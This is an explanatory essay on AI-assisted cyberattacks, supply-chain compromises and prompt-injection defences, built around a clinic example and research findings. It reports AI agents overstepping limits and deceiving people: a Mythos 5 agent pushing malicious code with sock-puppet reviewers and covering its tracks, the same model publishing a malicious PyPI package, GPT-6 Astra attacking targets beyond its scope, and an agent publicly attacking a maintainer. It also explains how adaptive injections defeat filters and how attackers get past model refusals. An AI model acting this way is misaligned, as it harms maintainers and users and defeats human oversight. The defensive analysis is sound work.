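Filters meant to stop commercial AI models from helping intruders can also delay a victim's investigation. Hugging Face first asked some of these models to analyse the attack logs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days.

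In November California sued OpenAI over the incident. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards, and calls the intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

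### ARTEX

Deliberate attackers don't need an experimental model from OpenAI. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and other groups were using ARTEX, a free program that turns a plain-language instruction into commands for a team of AI agents. Its developer released it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI found some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

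ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and apparently accept requests when a user describes an attack as a security test. The bureau also says that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complicated operations against several targets at once.

The three-hour figure applies only to some intrusions, which may be the fastest or those against the least protected organisations. Privileged access to one system is also not the same as control of an organisation. Even so, a defender who checks the alerts each morning may be too late.

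Counts of ARTEX's victims vary with how people define a victim. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports, citing CrowdStrike, that one Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* attributes to CrowdStrike a claim that the same group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. One of these accounts may treat attempts as break-ins. The same confusion affects the compromise of ConnectWise's cloud-backup customers, where the FBI's figure of more than 2,250 refers to attempted sign-ins.

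Other cases clearly did serious harm. The FBI cites attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. It says the attackers used ARTEX in most of them and stole about 8.2 million records.

The agents' own reports are weak evidence that their attacks succeeded. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems in October and November but could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Many of the agents were searching for keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches.

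### Making a stolen credential less useful

A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a thief who finds an old one can't use it. If the 14 credentials in the public dataset had expired, the agents would have needed another way to upload their files. Expiry helps less against an intruder who uses a credential within seconds of finding it. An intruder who controls a machine can often request a new credential whenever the machine could.

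Narrow permissions limit the damage in those cases. At Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 agent obtained a single machine's temporary credential, which let it read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for anything broader. By contrast, the shared identity with full administrator rights made other agents administrators of two clusters in a second. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends both measures, along with monitoring for program accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

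Network separation puts barriers between groups of machines. The clinic could place its billing server on a network that the reception computer can't reach, which would add steps to an attack that began with the receptionist's password. The FBI similarly advises organisations to let only trusted networks reach the pages where staff administer cloud services. Agents can still cross such barriers. GPT-5.5 crossed two in one of the AgentCyberRange networks by relaying its traffic through machines it already controlled. At Hugging Face, the agents used a stolen key to connect an outside machine to the internal network, and a barrier that accepts such a key adds little protection once an intruder has it.

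Phishing-resistant login protects people's accounts better than passwords do. The user logs in with a passkey stored on a phone or computer, or with a small hardware key, and either one works only on the genuine website. A fake login page gets nothing that an attacker can reuse, and there is no password to leak. This would probably have kept the intruder out of the receptionist's account. It would have made little difference once the agents were inside Hugging Face, because they mostly used credentials that programs present to one another, with no person there to approve the login. An intruder who already controls the receptionist's computer can also wait for her to log in and then use her session.

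These measures work best when an intruder has to defeat each one separately. OpenAI recommends overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. In effect, this gives the attacker more steps to complete and ensures that no single credential can remove them.

Defenders can also make failed attempts more likely to expose an attacker. The clinic's technician could leave a false administrator password in a file and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. Staff would have no legitimate reason to try it, but an agent that tests every password it finds probably would. The alert has to reach somebody who will act on it, even on a Saturday night.

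## Altering software before it reaches its users

Even if the clinic follows all the advice about credentials, it could still install an intruder's code itself when it updates the packages in its website. Every update runs with the website's own permissions, so an attacker who alters one of those packages doesn't have to guess a password or get past a barrier in the clinic's network, and may not know the clinic exists.

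### The path of one line of code

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small package that displays dates, and a clinic's booking calendar uses it. Code that the volunteer adds passes through several stages before it runs on the clinic's server.

| Stage | What happens to the line | Whom the clinic is trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A maintainer writes it or accepts it from a contributor | The maintainer, and anyone else who can approve changes |
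| Build system | A machine turns the source code into a finished package | Whoever controls that machine, its tools and its credentials |
| Package registry | A public library stores the package under its name | The holder of the publishing account, and the registry's staff |
| The developer's own build | The clinic's developer combines the package with many others | The maintainers of every package that those packages need |
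| Update server | The finished software goes out to customers | The company that runs the server and signs the update |

A developer may choose only ten packages for a site, but these depend on others, so the site could easily contain hundreds. Each stage of software production and delivery mostly accepts what the previous one sends. In 2020 intruders altered the build system of SolarWinds, an American company that makes network-management software. The company's stored source code was unchanged, but the company signed the altered update and delivered it to as many as 18,000 customers.

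Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading source code can't rule out such tampering. His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Thompson's altered compiler recognised the program that checks passwords and inserted a back door into it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added a second trick. When the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both tricks into the copy. Thompson could then delete them from the source code. Neither program's source code would show any tampering, but every new compiler built this way would still insert the back door.

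He concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. Hardly anyone can write all the code they use, so the clinic's safety depends on the people who maintain its software.

### The takeover of xz

In 2024 an attacker exploited that dependence through xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One unpaid volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements and gradually took over much of the work. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* describes how the attacker pressed the volunteer for the role of trusted maintainer, partly by arguing that slow updates were letting users down. Willison notes that presumed accomplices joined in the bullying.

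Jia Tan then published two versions with a back door that could have given the attacker control of many Linux servers. Jia Tan hid most of the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the download for each release but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally read the code. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He found the back door before it reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems.

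A similar attempt nearly succeeded about three years earlier at F-Droid, an app store for Android phones. A new contributor submitted an improvement to the search function that users had often requested, and unfamiliar accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it. The submitted code contained an SQL injection flaw.

Nobody has shown that AI played a part in either case. The xz attacker spent more than two years on a single project, and few groups could sustain that effort on dozens of projects at once. AI agents might greatly reduce the effort required. The agents would need believable identities, with working email addresses and some history, and their contributions would have to be good enough for a maintainer to want more. They would also have to hide the harmful code from somebody who knows the program well. An easier method is to publish a package under a name that people will install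 by mistake, since this requires no maintainer's approval.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried something close to the xz method on a real project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

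Mythos 5 therefore accounts for nine of the 10 runs, or about a fifth of the model's 43 runs. These nine were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

That agent, whose task was to break into a simulated network, looked up the maintainers of a real open-source project on GitHub and submitted a pull request containing malicious code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned its maintainer. The agent then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, it also used a second account to pose as an independent user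 who had reviewed the code and found it safe, and timed the comments so that the two accounts would seem unrelated. It sent five file transfers under invented names. Two contained malicious code, and the others mostly urged the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

The agent had copied the pressure in the xz case but not the two years of useful work that came before it. That may be why it failed, since a maintainer has little reason to trust a stranger whose account is a few days old. But the attempt took very little effort, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

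The incident is good evidence that a current model can create false identities and keep up a deception for days without anyone asking it to. Scientific American reports that AISI considered it the clearest example it had seen of such behaviour towards a real person. The incident is weaker evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the permitted limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. The instructions named the networks that agents could attack but, as OpenAI points out, did not cover how agents could use the internet. AISI is also unsure how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

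Agents outside such tests can put pressure on maintainers too. heise online's *WTF* reports that an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting package matplotlib, after the project rejected its code. The agent published an apology a day later. Shambaugh sees the episode as a sign that the systems people use to judge reputation and identity are breaking down. The xz attacker needed accomplices, or at least several false accounts, to wear down one volunteer, and agents could supply any number of either.

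### A package name that nobody owned

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case that needed no maintainer. In a test, Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional company's documents telling new programmers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package of that name existed. Mythos 5 registered the name and published a malicious package under it, so that anyone who followed the instructions would run its code. It needed an email address to create the PyPI account, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It tried to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that didn't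 require one.

The package was on PyPI for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. In that time it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code copied the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

Much of the total of 15 may have come from automated scanners that download almost everything new, rather than from people making a mistake. The fictional company had no real programmers, and Anthropic mentions scanners installing the package. A package name that real companies use in their own instructions would probably attract more victims. Attackers can also register the names of nonexistent packages that AI coding assistants recommend.

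Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, including this one, in which Claude broke into real systems. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 was far higher, but AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and counted a wider range of actions.

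### Astra's simulated attacks

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a simulated internet where it could not harm anyone. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, though nobody had asked for one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

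Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra, after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, proposed attacking a target outside the test's limits. It chose a piece of third-party software, studied it and wrote malicious code for it. It created false identities, sent the project some harmless contributions, and used other identities to post supportive comments. The reviewer then approved the malicious code. The harmless contributions are the part of the xz method that Mythos 5 had skipped in July.

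These rates were measured under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which are meant to block this behaviour in the public version. The reviewer was simulated and may have been easier to fool than a real maintainer. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. AISI considers this the main limitation of the results. A model that recognises a simulation could be more willing to attack, because no harm would follow, or more careful, because somebody is probably watching.

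Supervision was also weak. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But when AISI rewrote the instructions to restrict the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

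In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra went beyond its authorised target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the accompanying system card describes them. The two sets of results could both be accurate, because a model can respect limits in its developer's tests and break them in a longer, harder task. A score of 0% on one test is therefore weak evidence that the model will respect limits in another.

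### Malware that spreads from package to package

Criminals already attack packages on a large scale without an agent's judgement. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the other packages the key controlled. A worm like this keeps spreading as long as each infected publisher passes it to more than one other, on average, before someone removes it.

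The Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which Microsoft described on 20 May 2026, compromised npm packages in the @antv family, which are used to draw charts. It stole the credentials that build systems use to test and publish software, according to CIAOPS's *CIA Brief 20260523* (2026). Someone who steals these credentials may be able to publish new versions in the project's name. The brief doesn't mention AI, and a fixed script can search for credentials and republish packages without it. AI might help an attacker write the malware or vary it to avoid detection, but worms like this spread quickly mainly because packages are installed automatically.

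State-backed attackers use the same route. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two tampered versions of Axios, a package that programs use to exchange data with websites. Microsoft attributes the attack to a North Korean state actor.

### What the checks can catch

A developer can sign a package with a secret key, which lets the clinic's software check that the package came from the key's holder and hasn't been changed since. Newer systems also record which source code and build system produced the package. These checks reveal when someone has swapped the package on a registry or an update server, but not when a malicious maintainer has altered it, because the maintainer's signature is genuine. Jia Tan signed the altered versions of xz, and SolarWinds unknowingly signed its altered update. Malware that controls a project's build system may also be able to get a valid signature for an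 infected version.

Reproducible builds can reveal tampering with the build system. Several people compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the results, which should be identical down to the last bit. Developers first have to remove harmless differences, such as the time of the build. If someone has tampered with one machine, its result won't match the others. This would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack if outsiders had been able to compile the company's private source code. Reproducible builds don't reveal harmful code that is already in the source, because every machine reproduces it. People who rebuilt xz from the release download would all have got the same back door. Comparing that download with the public repository would have revealed the extra script.

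Thompson's compiler would also pass the test if everyone used it. David A. Wheeler proposed a remedy in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should be identical to it. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection.

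Waiting to adopt new versions is simpler. The clinic's developer sets the site to ignore any package version less than, for example, a week old, which gives scanners and other users time to find a problem. PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package within about an hour, so even a one-day delay would have been enough. A delay also slows a worm, since registries can remove infected versions before many people install them. But a delay fails against patient attackers. The first altered version of xz was public for 34 days before Freund reported the back door.

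Waiting a week also leaves known flaws unpatched for a week longer, which would have been dangerous after the PHP fix in October. The developer could exempt urgent security fixes from the delay, but an attacker who controls a package can describe a malicious version as one. A sensible compromise is to exempt only fixes that somebody outside the project has confirmed, although confirmation will delay them a little.

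Requiring two people to approve each change could catch harmful code that other checks miss, because an attacker who wins over one maintainer still has to get past the other. This offers little protection if the attacker also controls the second account, and many small projects have only one active maintainer. *PuRe Defender* models the choice of reviewer as a game against an attacker who avoids suspicion, and takes account of each maintainer's expertise and availability. Even an expert can miss well-hidden code, and a tired volunteer with dozens of AI-written pull requests to read is more likely to miss it. An AI reviewer would save time but might itself be manipulated, since the agent in AISI's July incident also planted prompt injections for AI coding assistants.

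### One supplier's key

None of these checks would have protected the customers of ConnectWise, an American software company, because the attackers used a stolen credential rather than altering a package. The clinic's weekly technician might work for one of the many outside IT firms that use ConnectWise's products. One product, Cloud Backup, copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, an online office service. To allow this, an administrator at each customer gives the application broad permission to read and write data without anyone logging in.

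Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that a single application credential worked for every customer that had given permission. On 15 October 2026 attackers used it for less than two and a half hours. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 organisations' accounts. Microsoft calls this a supply-chain attack because a break-in at one supplier gave access to the customers of many different IT firms.

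Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-linked group, and says the group used the AI hacking program ARTEX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*, ARTEX sped up the group's scanning, password guessing and abuse of application permissions. The group made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against more than 2,250 organisations. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most of the group's targeting failed.

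AI was therefore involved, but may not have been essential. Huntress saw the sign-ins move through customers' accounts in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, which suggests an ordinary script working through a list. Once the attackers had the credential, they needed only a script to try it everywhere. AI could have contributed more to the original theft or to the work inside each account. On 20 October, ConnectWise wrote in its *Latest Advisories* (2026) that it was still trying to determine how the attackers first got in.

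Attackers had done similar things without agents. In 2021, according to The Record, a criminal group compromised 60 direct customers of Kaseya, another supplier of IT-management software, and through them reached about 1,500 businesses. CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault's SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025), which did not mention AI, warned that intruders might have obtained the secrets of a different Microsoft 365 backup service.

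ConnectWise suspended the service and replaced the application. The new application uses short-lived credentials and stores no secret that an attacker could steal, though it still depends on the permissions each customer grants. Backups became available again from 28 October, but only for customers that authorised the new application.

Reconnecting the backup doesn't remove an intruder who already has access. In one customer's account, a ConnectWise application gave itself global administrator rights a few hours before the main attack. Within about five minutes, it added new credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's security product. Those credentials would have kept working until 2028, even with every ConnectWise application switched off.

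## Steering the AI assistants that other software already contains

If the clinic's staff use an AI assistant that reads patients' messages, an attacker who wants to change the clinic's calendar can write to the assistant. The attacker may not need a stolen credential or an altered package, because the assistant already has a valid login and the clinic installed it on purpose.

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The clinic's software builds this sequence by joining the developer's instructions, the receptionist's request and whatever the assistant needs to read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. Developers usually put labels between these parts and train the model to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user. But the labels are tokens too, and training makes the model less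 likely to follow instructions in the material it reads without ruling it out.

Databases can separate instructions from data more firmly than language models can. To prevent SQL injection, programmers use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command first, then treats the text only as a value to store or look up. If a visitor types a database command into the name box, the database stores it as a name and doesn't run it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models have no equivalent, because they handle instructions and data in the same way.

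### One note in the booking form

Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant each morning to read the notes that patients typed overnight and deal with their requests. One patient writes that he would prefer a morning appointment, then adds a sentence asking the assistant to put a smiley face in the title of every appointment on Friday.

The clinic's software adds the patient's note to the receptionist's request and sends everything to the model. The model has to act on some of the note, since the receptionist wanted to move him to the morning. It can only distinguish the two requests by judging what a patient is entitled to ask for. If it judges wrongly, it produces a command to edit Friday's appointments. The calendar server confirms that the assistant's account may edit them and makes the change. The server would have refused the same command from the patient's own account.

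A smiley face is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to steal patients' details. The attacker would need all three of these conditions: the assistant can see private data, it reads untrusted text that the attacker can supply, and it can send data out. If the assistant can see only the opening hours, it has nothing private to leak. If it reads only what staff write, a stranger can't influence it. If it can't send anything, the details stay inside the clinic, although "sending" includes less obvious actions such as opening a web address that contains the data.

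Sabotage requires less, since an attacker can delete bookings through an assistant that can change the calendar, even if it can't read medical records. Even an assistant that can only write summaries could falsely tell the receptionist that a patient had cancelled, and she might then delete the booking herself. But most of the serious cases involve an assistant that can read private data, receives text from outsiders, and can send information out. Many useful assistants meet all three conditions. An email assistant can read a mailbox full of private messages, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and can reply. A computer-use agent in a logged-in browser has much the same access and exposure.

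### Attackers who revise their attempts

Researchers usually test an agent by giving it an ordinary task, planting an instruction in something it reads, and checking whether it carries the instruction out. Many early tests used a fixed list of planted instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that such tests can make defences look stronger than they are. They attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own rules. Their attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker revised each attempt based on how the defended system had responded to earlier ones. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model trained to resist injections,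 the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

People were still better attackers than automated search in 2025. On a selection of the same scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time, while contestants in a public competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

The best comparison of models from late 2025 comes from another public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

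Those percentages are shares of attempts. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%, and this second figure matters more to an attacker who needs only one success. But contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a stranger writing to the clinic would not have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

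Adaptive attacks still succeed far more often than fixed ones against newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections, used unchanged, succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five. Many of these attacks only corrupted the agent's answer. When the attack had to change something in an application, the rate fell to 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

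*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most demanding test so far. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that worked in pairs, posted notes about what they had learned and could see one another's best attempts. They had 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to book a chemistry lesson, and the booking system's reply contains text intended to make the assistant record a blood-pressure reading instead.

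With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Argon itself, 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 99% against three models that anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. Within the first 150 tries, Argon broke its own defences in 13% of scenarios, while three weaker Gemini models never did.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product. Google switched off the defences it normally puts around its models, along with the safety filters that might have stopped Argon from writing the attacks. The planted requests were also harmless, so models were less likely to refuse them than a request to send out patient records. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless requests to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, rather than whether it recognises harm. They point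 out that an attacker may be able to combine harmless steps to produce a harmful result. In a smaller test with Google's defences switched on, a weaker attacker using GLM-5.3 broke an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

### What a hundred tries can do

If a model resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

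Real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured rates from tests by the security company Gray Swan with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, come from an earlier test, so they are not comparable with the rest. The other figures are Anthropic's, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

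| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

As in the simulated company networks, repeating an attack helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because attacks succeed within a few tries in some scenarios and never succeed in others. Even so, Opus 4.5 resisted 95% of single attempts but failed more often than not when attempts were repeated.

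Attempts are also cheap. *SecPO* (2026) measured the cost of automated attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough for many organisations to run themselves. The average successful attack took 109 queries and cost $5.92. After the model was trained further to resist injections, the average rose to 227 queries and $34.90. The training also cut the success rate roughly tenfold, but someone who wants a clinic's patient list could easily afford $35.

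A hundred strange notes in one night might make the receptionist suspicious. If the clinic's assistant uses a model that anyone can rent or download, an attacker can avoid this by practising on a private copy and sending the clinic only a note that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacker would still have to guess how the clinic had set up its assistant.

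Some developers do not publish enough for a buyer to judge how well their models resist prompt injection. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for one, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and Google gave no injection results for Gemini 3. Given the work of Nasr and colleagues, a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of safety.

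### Cases outside the laboratory

People have used prompt injection for small advantages. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who put instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give them favourable reviews. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

Coding assistants are a more valuable target because they read other people's files and can run commands on a programmer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports Google's view that the spread of these tools contributed to several large supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026. Attackers have already altered package descriptions to make assistants recommend malicious code. The agent that approached a real maintainer in July also left prompt injections for coding assistants.

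A demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI, suggests that such an attack can look ordinary. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*, the researchers made a normal-looking code project whose installation produced a routine error. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, ran the project's set-up script to fix the error, and the script fetched and ran a command that gave the researchers control of the machine. Because the command was stored outside the project, neither a scanner nor the assistant could have found it in the project's files. The demonstration had no real victim, but programmers often ask assistants to install unfamiliar projects.

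Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe by a group that Google suspects is North Korean. The attackers posed as recruiters, with AI-generated profile photos, and invited employees to fake online meetings, where they persuaded the employees to run "diagnostic" scripts that let the attackers in. They then reached the companies' internal code and changed Claude Code's settings files in it so that starting the assistant downloaded a backdoor.

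The attackers tampered with configuration rather than using prompt injection. The program followed its settings file as designed, so they didn't have to mislead the model, and a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped them. Companies can defend against this by restricting who may change such files and reviewing the changes as carefully as they review code. The attack also differs from package malware, because the intruders changed files inside companies they had already broken into. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports a case of package malware, in which an altered Claude Code extension affected up to 5,000 users of the Cursor editor in October.

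None of these cases shows a criminal robbing someone through prompt injection alone, but successful injections may go unnoticed. Users tend to read only an agent's final reply, and the Gray Swan contestants produced thousands of attacks that left no sign in it. At the clinic, the calendar's log would show only that the assistant's account had made the change.

### What each defence costs

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong places. This has worked better than the results of 2025 suggested. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of attacks after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The attacks that still succeed after such training tend to look like part of the assistant's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks that *SecPO* examined in one set of tests, the agent also completed the user's real task. Training could make an assistant less useful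 if it learns to ignore too much. For example, a clinic wants its assistant to follow the instruction when a patient writes "please ring my daughter instead".

A filter is a separate program that checks text before or after the model handles it. Nasr and colleagues got past three of four input filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections resembled ordinary office policy, such as a rule that anyone who reschedules a meeting must delete a certain file. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also block more harmless messages. If it wrongly blocked one message in a hundred, a clinic that receives 60 patient messages a day would miss one about every other day.

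Filters for web agents have done no better against determined attackers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested deceptive pop-ups on agents protected by about ten defences, and the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Against a browser agent protected by one of these defences, SnapGuard, the success rate rose from 16% to 81% after the attacks were adapted to it.

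Checking the model's output can be more reliable if the checking program is given exactly what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Those attackers were users trying to extract a secret directly. A program can search a reply for a known password fairly easily, but it would have more trouble detecting that an email to a real patient contains another patient's test results.

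The assistant can also ask a person for approval before it acts. This would probably have protected Friday's appointments from the smiley faces, since the receptionist would have wondered why the assistant wanted to edit them all. But if she has to approve all 60 changes every morning, she saves little time and will soon approve them without reading them. A well-written injection also makes the requested action look like a necessary step. Dziemian and colleagues consider the full record of an agent's actions too long and complicated for people to check effectively. Asking for approval is more useful for rare and serious actions, such as emailing an address the clinic has never used before.

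The remaining approach is to assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what can happen next. David C recommends that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a patient's note, the clinic's assistant could then change only that patient's bookings. The server would reject the smiley-face command even if the model tried to carry it out.

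A stricter design uses two models. One reads the note but has no tools, and can only fill in a short form with a preferred day and a reason chosen from a list. The other has access to the calendar but sees only the completed form. A malicious patient could still give a false reason, but couldn't pass a command to the second model. This design is less flexible, because the form has no space for a request like "my daughter is seeing you on Tuesday, could we come together?", so the receptionist has to handle it herself.

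*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a milder version called Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against rules enforced outside the model. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a simulated workplace chat and 19% in a simulated bank. With it, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average across all the applications, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The contrast with Nasr and colleagues' results is encouraging, but the adapted attack was a single handmade template, and a swarm like Google DeepMind's might do better. Rules also can't prevent harm done through permitted actions, such as moving a patient's own appointment to a day when she can't come.

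### Whether a complete solution is possible

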